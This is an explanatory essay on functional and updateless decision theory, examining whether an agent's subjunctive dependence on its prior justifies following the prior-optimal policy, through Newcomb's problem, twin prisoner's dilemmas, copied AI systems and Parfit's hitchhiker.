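# Subjunctive dependence on one's own prior, and whether it justifies acting only as that prior would have planned

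## The question and the decision theories behind it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. On the usual account, the agent has probabilities for the ways the world might be and a utility function that scores the outcomes. It chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average score weighted by the probabilities. This account does not specify whether an agent that has learned something should use its current probabilities or the ones it started with. It also does not specify what else in the world the agent should imagine being different when it imagines acting differently.

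An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) or updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses as if it fixed the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including in the mind of anyone who predicts the agent by working through its reasoning. It weighs the results by its original probabilities, whatever it has learned since. Taken strictly, this means the agent must always act as it would have planned to under those original probabilities. Following this rule can mean carrying out a plan that the agent knows for certain will now lose it money and bring nothing back. A natural defence of the rule appeals to the link between the agent and its copies, predecessors or predictors. The question is whether that link can justify the rule.

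### Priors, policies and Newcomb's problem

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before making the relevant observations. The agent updates, or conditions, on an observation by removing every possibility the observation excludes and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to one. A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, for example "take an umbrella if the sky is grey, otherwise leave it." The prior-optimal policy, often called "ex ante optimal," is the one with the highest expected utility under the prior. The prior-consistency rule permits only the action that this policy assigns to the agent's situation.

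The two older theories in the dispute recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents the problem as follows. An agent faces a transparent box A holding $1,000 and an opaque box B holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only B. The predictor has already left, and the agent can now take only B ("one-boxing") or take both boxes ("two-boxing").

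Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent picks the act that would be the best news about the world:

$$\text{EDT}(P,x)=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}(V \mid \text{OBS}=x,\ \text{ACT}=a)$$

Here *P* is the prior, *x* the observation, *a* an act, *V* the utility of the outcome and E the expected value, while "argmax" selects the act that maximizes the expression after it. In Newcomb's problem the agent has seen nothing relevant, so only the act matters. One-boxing is good evidence that the predictor foresaw it, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent one-boxes.

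Under causal decision theory (CDT), only the effects of the act count:

$$\text{CDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}(V \mid \text{do}(\text{ACT}=a),\ \text{OBS}=x)$$

*G* is a graph of what causes what. The operator "do", introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets a variable, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged. The contents of box B are not downstream of the act, so the probability *p* that the box is full is the same whichever act the agent chooses. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*, so the agent takes both boxes. The predictor has usually predicted this and left box B empty, so the agent usually gets only $1,000.

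This argument remains unsettled. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, gives both theories new formal definitions and proposes a competitor in which agents maximise a subjective model of their own counterfactual utility.

The prior alone does not determine the prior-optimal policy. One also needs a view about what a policy can influence, which FDT supplies. An agent that could settle its policy early enough would choose to one-box. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a predictor that works from the agent's DNA at birth. For a causal decision theorist, any plan the agent forms after birth comes too late to affect the prediction, so the best plan is still to two-box.

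### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate their view with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each computing 6288 + 1048. Their designs may differ and no signal passes between them, but if one displays 7336, the other will too, barring a fault. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. Here, if the function's output had been different, both calculators would have displayed a different number.

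*Functional Decision Theory* answers a sceptic who could say that this is just indirect causation, because both calculators descend from the same history of mathematics and engineering. It places the calculators on different sides of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. The displays still agree, and it is hard to name a cause of the agreement. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe in Paris who copies down what a calculator shows depends on it both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written a different number if it had shown one.

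Correlation is weaker than subjunctive dependence. Suppose the Paris calculator is pink and, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo. Someone who knew that the colours matched could infer either from the other. But if the Paris calculator had been green, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

The predictor in Newcomb's problem is like a second calculator doing the same sum as the agent. She has an accurate model of the agent's decision function, in effect a twin of the agent in her mind. Errors in the model weaken the dependence but don't remove it, much as a faulty calculator is still some guide to what a working one would show. The order of events doesn't matter either. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) allows that the prediction may come before the agent's birth.

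The same paper uses a case to show what goes wrong when an agent treats correlation as dependence. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and she would pay on receiving it, or there are termites and she would refuse. The letter explains all this, and it arrives. Given that it has arrived, paying proves that the house is free of termites and refusing proves that it is infested, so under EDT she pays. But whether the house has termites doesn't depend on any computation of what she would do. Her disposition affects only when the letter comes. If *t* is the probability of termites, a homeowner disposed to pay loses $1,000,000 with probability *t* and $1,000 with probability 1 − *t*, while one disposed to refuse loses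 $1,000,000 with probability *t* and nothing otherwise. She therefore refuses under FDT, as she does under CDT.

### The formula for functional decision theory

FDT keeps the form of CDT and moves the point of intervention:

$$\text{FDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \text{do}(\text{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a)\big)$$

The left side is the action for an agent with prior *P*, graph *G* and observation *x*. Besides physical causes, this graph includes a variable for the output of the agent's own decision function, with arrows to whatever depends on that output, such as the agent's act and any competent prediction of it. *P* now gives probabilities to all of these variables. As before, *a* ranges over the available actions and *V* is the utility of the outcome. The underlined expression on the right names the decision-function variable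 inside the agent's model. An agent can use the name without knowing the value, so it can suppose that the variable equals "one-box", recalculate everything downstream, then do the same for "two-box". Soares and Levinstein summarize this method as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." In Newcomb's problem the prediction is downstream, and the results are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. EDT gives the same numbers, but here the agent reached them without treating its act as evidence.

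The position of *x* in the formulas matters most for the prior-consistency rule. In the formulas for EDT and CDT, the observation *x* is to the right of the bar, so the agent conditions on it as a known fact. In the formula for FDT, *x* appears only in the name of a variable. An FDT agent that sees *y* instead of *x* intervenes on the variable FDT(*P*, *G*, *y*) instead of FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*), and does not condition *P* on anything.

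A version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes shows the effect. The predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing B full, will take B alone. Suppose the agent sees $1,000,000 in B. A follower of EDT or CDT conditions on this, compares $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for one, and takes both. A follower of FDT intervenes on the output of its function at the input "full". If that output is "one-box", then 99% of the time B is full and the agent gets $1,000,000, and 1% of the time B is empty and the agent takes the $1,000 from A, for an average of $990,010. If the output is "two-box", the average is $11,000. The agent therefore takes only B, because it still includes the case where B is empty, weighted by its prior probability, even though it can see that B is full.

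Applying the formula requires a graph, and nobody yet knows how to derive one from observation in general. A function's output is logically necessary, so supposing a different output means supposing something impossible, and no settled theory covers such suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They are somewhat encouraged that mathematicians reason quite well about what would follow if an undecided conjecture were false. But in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) think no one can say, even in principle, how an agent following FDT would find out what it needs to know. Thought experiments with exact copies and stipulated predictors mostly hide the difficulty, because the description of the case supplies the graph, though one can still doubt which function a given system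 computes.

### Dai's updateless theory

UDT is the older of the two theories. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm *S*, which receives an input *X* (all its memories and sense data) and must return an output. Dai treats the world as a program that calls *S* as a subroutine. *S* may be unsure which program the world is, so it has a list of candidates with a fixed weight for each. For every possible output, *S* works out how the programs would run, then returns the output with the best expected result.

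The post appeared on the forum LessWrong on 13 August 2009. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, it did not yet use the name "updateless", but it already contained the feature the name refers to, which is that *S* never updates. If a program never calls *S* with the input *X* and does not depend on its output in any other way, it contributes the same amount whatever *S* returns, so *S* can leave it out of the comparison. Dai points out that *S* does not need to set the probabilities of such programs to zero and rescale the others.

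In this first form the algorithm chooses an output for the one input it has received. Dai later changed it to choose a whole policy at once, and gave the new version the name UDT1.1. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes its central quantity as

$$EU(f)=\sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

where *f* is a policy, *E* is a complete history of how the world programs might run, *U*(*E*) is the utility of that history, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of the history if the algorithm were to implement *f*. The agent finds the policy *f*\* with the highest value. Only then does it look up its actual input and return *f*\*(*X*). The search for *f*\* uses no observation at all.

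A puzzle shows why the change was necessary. Two copies of an agent learn that they are number 1 and number 2. Each must pick A or B, and each wins $10 if their picks differ and nothing if they match. If each copy considers only what to return on its own number, it finds A and B equally good, so both may pick A and win nothing. If each copy instead compares all four policies for the two numbers, it finds that "A if 1, B if 2" and "B if 1, A if 2" tie for best. If the copies break ties the same way, they choose the same policy and both win.

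Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, separate two ideas in Dai's theory, choosing among policies and treating every instance of an algorithm as giving the same output. They also give a general argument for the first, which is that an agent that chooses among policies can always behave like an agent that updates, because updating on everything is one of the policies open to it, whereas an updating agent cannot always behave like the policy-chooser. This is true, and it means that no updating agent can have a higher expected utility as calculated from the prior. But the dispute is about whether the prior is still the right basis for that calculation after the observation.

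### When updating and the prior agree

For most decisions the dispute makes no practical difference, and a short derivation shows why. Let *w* range over the ways the world might be, let *P*(*w*) be the prior probability of each, and let *x*(*w*) be the observation the agent makes in *w*. Assume that the policy π has no influence on which *w* is actual. Assume also that the payoff *u* in *w* depends only on *w* and on the action that π assigns to the observation the agent makes there. Then

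$$EU(\pi)=\sum_{w}P(w)\,u\big(w,\pi(x(w))\big)=\sum_{x}P(x)\sum_{w}P(w\mid x)\,u\big(w,\pi(x)\big)$$

The right-hand side groups the worlds by observation. The action π(*x*) appears only in the term for *x*, so one can find the best policy by maximising each term separately. If *P*(*x*) is positive, it is a constant factor that doesn't affect which action is best, and the rest of the term is expected utility under the updated probabilities. The prior-optimal policy therefore prescribes at *x* just what an updating agent would do there. If *P*(*x*) is zero, the term vanishes and the policy may prescribe any action at *x*.

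Dai's post contains an example. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw the agent states a probability *q* that the next ball will be red, and it receives a logarithmic score, which rewards confidence in what happens and punishes confidence in what does not. Take the moment after one red ball has come out. The part of the prior expectation that involves *q* at that moment is

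$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tfrac{4}{9}\log q+\tfrac{5}{9}\log(1-q)\right]$$

which is largest at *q* = 4/9. That is the answer an ordinary Bayesian gets by noticing that four of the nine remaining balls are red. The factor of one half, the prior probability of having drawn red first, makes no difference.

Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, describe it as well known that a rule with the highest expected payoff before the data arrive is still optimal afterwards, except perhaps for data to which the prior gives probability zero. An optimality criterion with this property is dynamically consistent, meaning that the agent still wants to carry out the plan it judged best at the start. The derivation relies on their assumption that the payoff depends only on the true state and the action taken at the data that actually came in. The result also needs a single prior,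 since rules that guard against the worst of several priors do not in general have the property.

When an agent acts more than once, an early action can affect what it later sees and does. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010) explains why this is not a problem by itself. If only the player and chance determine what happens, and the player forgets nothing, a player who updates can find the best plan by working backwards from the last move. This method can fail if the game also contains something whose behaviour depends on what the player would do in a certain situation, whether or not the player ever gets there. AlephNeil compares this element to a telepathic robot. The method can also fail if the player forgets, because a single choice then has to serve at several moments that the player cannot tell apart.

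The predictor with the transparent boxes is a robot of this kind. What the agent would do on seeing a full box determines whether the probability of seeing one is 99% or 1%. So *P*(*x*) is no longer a constant factor, and the sum does not split into terms that can be maximized separately. If an agent has one prior and a good memory, updating and following the prior-optimal policy lead to different actions only when what the agent would do in one branch (one way that chance or an unknown fact might have turned out) affects another.

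### Three ways to depend on one's own prior

The phrase "subjunctively depends on its prior" can describe three different relations between an FDT agent's choice and its prior. Such dependence can seem like a reason for the agent to act only as its prior would have planned.

In the simplest sense, an agent's choice depends on its prior because the prior is an input to its decision function. *P* is an argument of FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*), and a different *P* might have produced a different output. But *P* is also an argument of EDT and CDT. An updating agent computes its present probabilities from its prior and its observations, so its choice depends on the prior too. Since every theory in the dispute shares this kind of dependence, it gives no reason to prefer the prior to the updated probabilities.

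A second possibility is that somebody modelled the present choice in advance, either a predictor or an earlier self who worked out what the agent would later do and acted on the answer. Then something in the past depends on the output of the function the agent is computing now, and the agent has a practical reason to care because different outputs go with different results. This reason comes from the model, so it is the same whether the model was a stranger's or one's own. If the earlier self drew up a plan without working out what the later self would do, this dependence is missing, though the agent may still feel some obligation to the plan. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* traces the unusual verdicts to something like "cooperating with your past self", which it presents as a consideration from outside decision theory.

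Finally, an agent shares its prior with its counterfactual selves, the agents it would have been had it observed something else. They start from the same probabilities and run the same function, but on different inputs. Two calculators adding 6288 + 1048 and 6288 + 1049 also run the same function, and their displays need not match. Counterfactual selves that follow UDT1.1 have more in common, because the search for *f*\* takes no observation as input and is therefore the same computation in every branch. Selves that update have no such computation in common, since each maximises using its own updated probabilities. The selves therefore share this computation only if they already decide by the prior, so it would be circular to give the shared computation as their reason for deciding that way.

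### The argument from dependence to the prior

Put as strongly as the theories allow, the case for the prior-consistency rule runs as follows.

1. Another process computes the function that I now compute.
2. So I should treat its output as matching mine.
3. The results of that shared output should be weighed by my prior.
4. So I should not depart from the prior-optimal policy.

The first step is a factual claim whose truth varies from case to case. The second is the core of FDT, and a causal decision theorist rejects it. Someone who accepts both can still reject the third. An agent looking at a full transparent box may accept that the predictor's model and its own choice must match, barring error, and still hold that the possibility of an empty box should not affect its decision, because it can see that the box is full. MacDermott and colleagues treat the choice of which kind of dependence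 an agent recognises as separate from the choice of whether it conditions on what it sees.

An agent can also arrive at the prior-optimal act without the second and third steps. Cooper and colleagues consider an agent in the original Newcomb's problem who suspects that it may be a simulation the predictor is running to make her prediction. If the agent gives this a probability of one half, CDT alone favours one-boxing. In the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box, and outside it one-boxing costs $1,000, so the expected advantage of one-boxing is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. This agent weighs outcomes by its present beliefs about where it is, and it counts only causal effects. Cooper and colleagues prove that, with suitable beliefs of this sort, CDT permits the prior-optimal policy across a wide class of problems, though not in every problem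 where the other process responds to the agent's policy in sudden jumps. An act's agreement with the prior-optimal policy therefore does not by itself show that the agent should weigh outcomes by its prior.

The fourth step turns a way of weighing results into an absolute prohibition. When the sum splits and the prior gives the observation a positive probability, the prohibition makes no difference, because updating leads to the same act. When the prior gives the observation zero probability, the prior-optimal policy does not prescribe any particular act, so the prohibition rules nothing out. The prohibition matters only when branches affect one another, and then the agent has to follow the prior even if everything it has since learned favours another act.

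## Two copies of one program in a prisoner's dilemma

If an agent should ever treat another system's output as matching its own, it should when that system is its copy. Yudkowsky and Soares open their case for FDT with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The two sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, and each knows that the other reasons the same way from the same considerations.

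| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent gets nothing, twin $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent gets $1,001,000, twin nothing | $1,000 each |

A follower of CDT defects. Let *q* be the probability that the twin cooperates, which nothing the agent does can affect. Cooperating is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and defecting is worth *q* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more for every value of *q*. The twin reasons the same way, so each leaves with $1,000. David Lewis showed in 1979 that this is a form of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the contents of box B.

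Followers of EDT and FDT both cooperate, and they compare the same two payoffs, $1,000,000 and $1,000. An EDT agent treats her own cooperation as evidence that her twin cooperated too. An FDT agent supposes that the function she and her twin both compute outputs "cooperate" and works out what follows in both rooms.

EDT and FDT can differ when the agent already has firm beliefs about what she will do. Suppose she is certain that she will defect. Cooperating then has probability zero, so she cannot condition on it. EDT leaves such acts out of the comparison, so she defects. Under FDT she can still suppose that the function's output is "cooperate". Yudkowsky and Soares show that near-certainty can be just as harmful. In their example, an agent can take $1 or $100, but very occasionally a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, and then she needs a $1,000 check-up.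 If she believes that she almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 is evidence that a ray has struck, so she expects to lose $900 by taking it. Under EDT she therefore takes the $1, which keeps her belief true. Under FDT she takes the $100, because the ray doesn't depend on the output of her decision function.

### When the copies match only some of the time

Let *p* be the probability that the twin's choice matches the agent's, whichever choice the agent makes. Cooperating is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Defecting is worth *p* × $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000. Cooperating is better when

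$$1{,}000{,}000\,p>1{,}001{,}000-1{,}000{,}000\,p,\qquad\text{that is, when } p>0.5005$$

A twin only slightly more reliable than a coin is enough. This is because of the payoffs, as a general formula makes clear. Write *R* for what each player gets if both cooperate, *P* for what each gets if both defect, *T* for the payoff to a lone defector and *S* for the payoff to a lone cooperator. Cooperating is better when

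$$p>\frac{T-S}{(T-S)+(R-P)}$$

If two cooperators get 5 each, a lone defector 10, a lone cooperator 1 and two defectors 2 each, the threshold is 9/(9 + 3) = 0.75. Many pairs of similar people who would pass the test with the million-dollar payoffs would fail it with these.

The phrase "whichever choice the agent makes" is necessary. Two strangers who each cooperate 99% of the time make the same choice about 98% of the time, even though their choices are independent. Under FDT, the case for cooperating rests on how far the twin's choice depends on the function the agent is computing. Let *s* be the probability that the twin runs the same function, and suppose that otherwise the twin's choice is independent of the agent's. In the million-dollar game, cooperating always costs the agent $1,000, and it brings her $1,000,000 if the twin runs the same function. So she should cooperate if *s* × $1,000,000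 is more than $1,000, that is, if *s* is above 0.001. This agrees with the earlier threshold, since *s* = 0.001 gives a match rate of 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005 if a twin running a different function cooperates half the time.

### Writing on a distant whiteboard

In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) makes the players software, so there is no doubt that they match. A deterministic AI system wants money only for itself and doesn't care about its copies. The authorities copy it exactly and move the copy so far away that no signal could pass between the two before both have chosen. They give both systems identical inputs, including a simulated room with a whiteboard and some markers. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself, so the four payoffs are the same as before.

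If one system wants a sentence to appear on the distant whiteboard, it can write that sentence on its own board. It couldn't make the two boards differ, even if someone offered it $10 million to do so. Carlsmith concludes that each system in a practical sense controls what the other does, but distinguishes this control from changing anything. Suppose the program is copied on Monday and the systems choose on Friday. The program and the inputs it will receive already determine what it will do, and nothing on Friday alters that. But if the system cooperates on Friday, anyone who runs an untouched copy of Monday's program on the same inputs will see it cooperate.

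Carlsmith objects that an agent following CDT compares sums it shouldn't expect to receive. If the agent is 99% sure its copy will defect, it values cooperating at $10,000 and defecting at $11,000. But if it cooperates with an exact copy, it will get $1,000,000, not $10,000.

A causal decision theorist can accept all these facts and still reject the word "control". She agrees that the two choices will match, but thinks that whatever the copy does, defecting leaves her $1,000 richer than cooperating would. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that holding the twin's choice fixed while varying one's own is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. They add that a deterministic causal decision theorist will perform only one act, so she too chooses by imagining things that cannot happen.

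MacAskill (2019) argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that CDT can assess characters as well as acts, which lets the causal theorist keep some of the appeal of cooperation. Defecting may be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for instance because other people can tell what sort of person one is. By the same reasoning, a system that knew it was about to be copied would have a causal reason to make itself a cooperator first, since the change would reach both copies. Carlsmith thinks the case for cooperating is just as good after the copying, when a change to one copy would no longer reach the other.

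If Carlsmith is right about this, the case for cooperating doesn't rest on any plan the program made on Monday. It doesn't rest on Monday's probabilities either, because neither copy has seen anything that bears on the payoffs, so the prior and the updated probabilities favour the same act. A follower of EDT, who updates, also cooperates. The dilemma is good evidence that dependence matters to choice, but it gives no reason to weigh results by the prior after learning something relevant.

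### The agent as its algorithm

Explanations of UDT often make a stronger claim, that "you" are your algorithm and therefore all of its instances. On this view, an agent with two copies in identical rooms doesn't need to ask which one it is. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, prefers to think of the agent as the algorithm acting through its instances, rather than as one instance controlling the others, because an agent's policy determines how its instances act and, in general, which instances exist.

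Soares (2022), in *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, makes the more limited claim that a whole person, with a body and a history, has no instance in the past and doesn't control it. But the person's decision procedure for some simple problem may well have a past instance, and that procedure controls what comes after each of its instances. Soares and Levinstein likewise describe agents as instantiations of a decision algorithm, combined with particular beliefs and goals.

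The strong claim would greatly help the prior-consistency rule. If the agent is the algorithm, an observation reaches only some of its instances, so the algorithm has a reason to keep taking into account the branches where its other instances are. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* belongs to a series of essays, *Decision theory and metaphysics* (2026). The series accepts that the practical recommendations follow from an ordinary account of commitment, but argues that the full theory makes no sense without certain metaphysical claims, and that those claims are true.

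The claim supports the rule only if there is a fact about which algorithm a physical system runs and the instances have a common interest in the results.

### Which function does a system compute?

MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. In his example, a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one does not. If the sign has its usual meaning abroad, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it, so the two run different algorithms. If a minus sign there marks a positive number, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. The physical facts are the same on either reading. MacAskill concludes that it is a matter of interpretation whether a predictor has run your algorithm, and so whether FDT recommends one-boxing. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) repeats the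 objection as part of a wider charge that FDT is underspecified.

One commenter on the critique replies that the calculators are clearly isomorphic (each state of one corresponds to a state of the other) and that the theory requires nothing more. If an agent's simulation outputs "une boîte" where the agent outputs "one box", the agent can still compare the results of the two pairs of outputs. Differences between them in weight or power consumption would matter only if the payoffs depended on those differences. This seems right about the calculators, since both displays depend on the same sum whatever the minus sign means.

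The reply doesn't address MacAskill's further point that, on most accounts of computation, many physical processes run many algorithms at once. If some process in the US economy happened to be isomorphic to the agent's decision procedure, the agent would have to imagine a different economy in order to imagine a different output. Abram Demski, a decision theorist who defends UDT in the same discussion, grants that this is one of the main obstacles to a satisfying account. Demski responds that we need facts about computation anyway, for example to say which organisms are suffering. Bayesians also already tolerate much indeterminacy about which probabilities represent a problem, though Demski admits that more would be worse.

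This objection is weakest for exact copies. They have the same structure and the same inputs, so they compute the same function under any interpretation applied to both. The objection is stronger when the resemblance is looser. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Demski thinks a little dependence could exist even in that case. If a tenth of Scots two-box because of a fairy tale they all read as children, then supposing that one of them chose differently might mean supposing that the whole tenth did. But *s* is determined by how much dependence there is, if any, and an agent can't estimate it by counting how often people's choices match. If there is no fact about which function the other person computes, *s* is not the probability of anything.

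MacAskill also objects that FDT's recommendation will change abruptly. If we alter a physical process that merely correlates with people's choices in tiny steps until it is a predictor, FDT must switch from two-boxing to one-boxing at some step. Demski answers that every theory on which agents should choose the best option has such abrupt changes, wherever the ranking of two options reverses. In the twin dilemma, the value of cooperating rises smoothly with *s*, and only the recommended act changes suddenly, at 0.001. This is a good answer if dependence comes in degrees, but it doesn't help if each step either creates an instance of the function or fails to.

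Even when the function is not in doubt, the agent has to work out what would follow if the function's output were different. Philosophers call this a counterpossible, a supposition that could not have been true. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of counterpossibles, whereas CDT can rely on Pearl's method of discovering causes. MacAskill objects that the laws of nature rest on mathematics, so a world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 may have no atoms in it, and that by the usual rules of logic a single contradiction implies everything. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They say an agent needs to know only something like how this predictor's forecast would differ if the agent's function had another output, and that people answer such questions tolerably well.

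They also consider having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different decision function. This doesn't avoid the problem, because the predictor is predicting the function the agent really has. The agent would have to imagine the predictor predicting as if that function had behaved differently, which raises the original question again. Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the FDT paper, asks why the agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood at all. "I am the kind of agent who chooses A" could be true, since there are possible agents who choose A. This works for the twins, because if one is the kind of agent who cooperates, so is the other. It avoids the impossibility, but the agent still has to judge what else would differ if it were that kind of agent. In the termite case, it must let whether the letter is sent vary while holding fixed whether there are termites.

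Soares and Fallenstein describe two formal approaches to filling this gap in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, one based on graphs and the other on proof search. Demski points to a toy theory in which a deterministic agent has a well-defined set of alternatives because it treats as possible whatever it cannot rule out by proof. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, treats the missing account as a separate challenge from FDT's counterintuitive verdicts. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) sketches a variant of FDT meant to avoid both MacAskill's and Schwarz's objections.

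### The same function with different interests

Each player in the twin dilemma cooperates because doing so raises her own payment from $1,000 to $1,000,000, so she doesn't need to care about the other player. Yudkowsky and Soares give a ten-person example, in which an agent can spend $1,000 to reach a voting booth and will receive $1,000,000 if and only if she and the nine others all vote. Agents who follow CDT stay at home unless they are already convinced that the others will vote. If the agents follow FDT and know that they all reason alike, they vote, again out of self-interest.

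So agents that share a function can have reason to cooperate without sharing an interest, and sharing a function does not give them a shared interest. Carlsmith's two systems run the same code, and each seeks money for "me", but "me" refers to a different recipient in each system. The discussion under MacAskill's critique shows what can go wrong, using a person and a simulation of that person who may each care only about themselves. A simpler case with two copies and small sums shows the problem more clearly.

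Two copies of a selfish agent wake in identical rooms. Each will soon learn whether it is number 1 or number 2. Copy 1 can then press a button that costs it $100 and gives copy 2 $1,000. Copy 2 has no decision to make. Before learning its number, each copy thinks it is equally likely to be either, so a policy of pressing the button is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450 to it. It would commit to pressing if it could, but it has no way to do so. Once copy 1 learns its number, it knows that pressing would cost it $100 and that the $1,000 would go to copy 2, which it doesn't care about.

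Under UDT, it presses. One commenter explains that UDT uses a utility function over whole histories of the world, with no pointer to show which person is "me". If the two copies' gains count equally, pressing adds $900 to the total. The commenter complains that this "essentially forces an agent to be altruistic to its copies", whatever it cares about. Another participant objects that even a selfish agent would have wanted to bind itself before looking, so a refusal only reflects a missed opportunity. But the selfish agent can answer that it did not bind itself and that, given its values, refusing is now rational. The first commenter knows of no reply to this, short of showing that such values are mistaken.

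The participants also discuss a compromise in which the agent, after the observation, adopts UDT with a utility function that counts only copies in exactly its present situation. It would then refuse in the button case. The commenter responds that this is a different and perhaps alien form of selfishness, which a person might hesitate to adopt. People plausibly have ordinary selfish values, so the commenter considers this a real problem for UDT as a theory for humans. The designers of an AI system could avoid giving it such values.

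A little algebra shows where the altruism comes from. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the amounts that the two copies receive. Before a selfish copy knows its number, it values any plan at

$$\tfrac{1}{2}u_1+\tfrac{1}{2}u_2$$

which is half the total. It therefore ranks plans exactly as an agent would who cared equally about both copies. Once it knows that it is number 1, it values plans at *u*₁ alone. The concern for copy 2 was the agent's uncertainty about its own position, and UDT preserves the effect of that uncertainty after it has gone. Someone might tell copy 1 that it is really the algorithm, and so gains $900 by pressing. But this assumes that copy 1 should go on counting both positions as it did before it saw its number, which is the very thing in dispute. Dependence between choices doesn't fill the gap either, because copy 2 makes no choice that could match copy 1's.

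### A rule against differing from one's copies

Carlsmith's two systems are exact copies with the same input, so they can't act differently. Someone impressed by the twin dilemma might adopt the rule "never act differently from your copies in the same situation," but it would not forbid anything these two systems could do.

If the copies are imperfect, they can act differently, and following the rule may then cost the agent money. In the million-dollar game, she gives up $1,000 for the chance that her twin's choice depends on hers, and any probability above 0.001 justifies it. If the twin's cooperation were worth only $1,500 to her, she would need a probability above two thirds. At one half, she would be giving up $1,000 for an expected $750. An agent who takes dependence seriously will therefore follow the rule in some cases and not in others, depending on the probability and the payoffs.

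The same difficulty arises if the "copy" is an earlier self who predicted what the agent would do. If the earlier self modelled her perfectly, she can't depart from the prediction. She can if the model was rough, perhaps because the two selves differ in ability, and how much that matters depends on how closely the model matched her.

A defender can reply that exact copies still choose between both cooperating and both defecting, and Carlsmith insists that this choice is up to them. A rule that names an output, such as "cooperate" or "do what the prior-optimal policy assigns", therefore has a use, because the copies could both break it. This reply is correct, but the dependence guarantees only that the copies will do the same thing. It doesn't determine what they should do or which probabilities they should use in deciding. Exact copies that update on what they have seen will match each other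 just as perfectly as exact copies that follow their prior.

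## Parfit's hitchhiker: paying a driver who has already saved you

Unlike the twins in the prisoner's dilemma, who learn nothing relevant before they choose, the agent in Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem knows when she chooses that she has already been saved. By then, the act her prior favours can bring her no further benefit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The driver will have no way to enforce this but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. The driver believes her promise and takes her to the city, where she must decide whether to pay.

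### The price of the ride, before and after

A hitchhiker whose policy is to pay can promise honestly. The driver believes her 99% of the time and wrongly leaves her behind 1% of the time, so by the prior her policy is worth

$$0.99\times(-\$1{,}000)+0.01\times(-\$1{,}000{,}000)=-\$10{,}990$$

If her policy is to refuse, her promise is a lie. The driver usually catches it, and the policy is worth

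$$0.99\times(-\$1{,}000{,}000)+0.01\times\$0=-\$990{,}000$$

Paying is the better policy by $979,010. With this driver, it would remain better at any fare up to just under $990,000. With a $1,000 fare, it would be better with any driver who is right at least slightly more than half the time.

In the city the ride is over, and refusing to pay saves her $1,000 at no cost. Under CDT she refuses because paying has no good effects. Under EDT she also refuses, because she already knows she is safe, and learning that she had paid would only be news that she was $1,000 poorer. If followers of these theories can foresee this in the desert, they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there.

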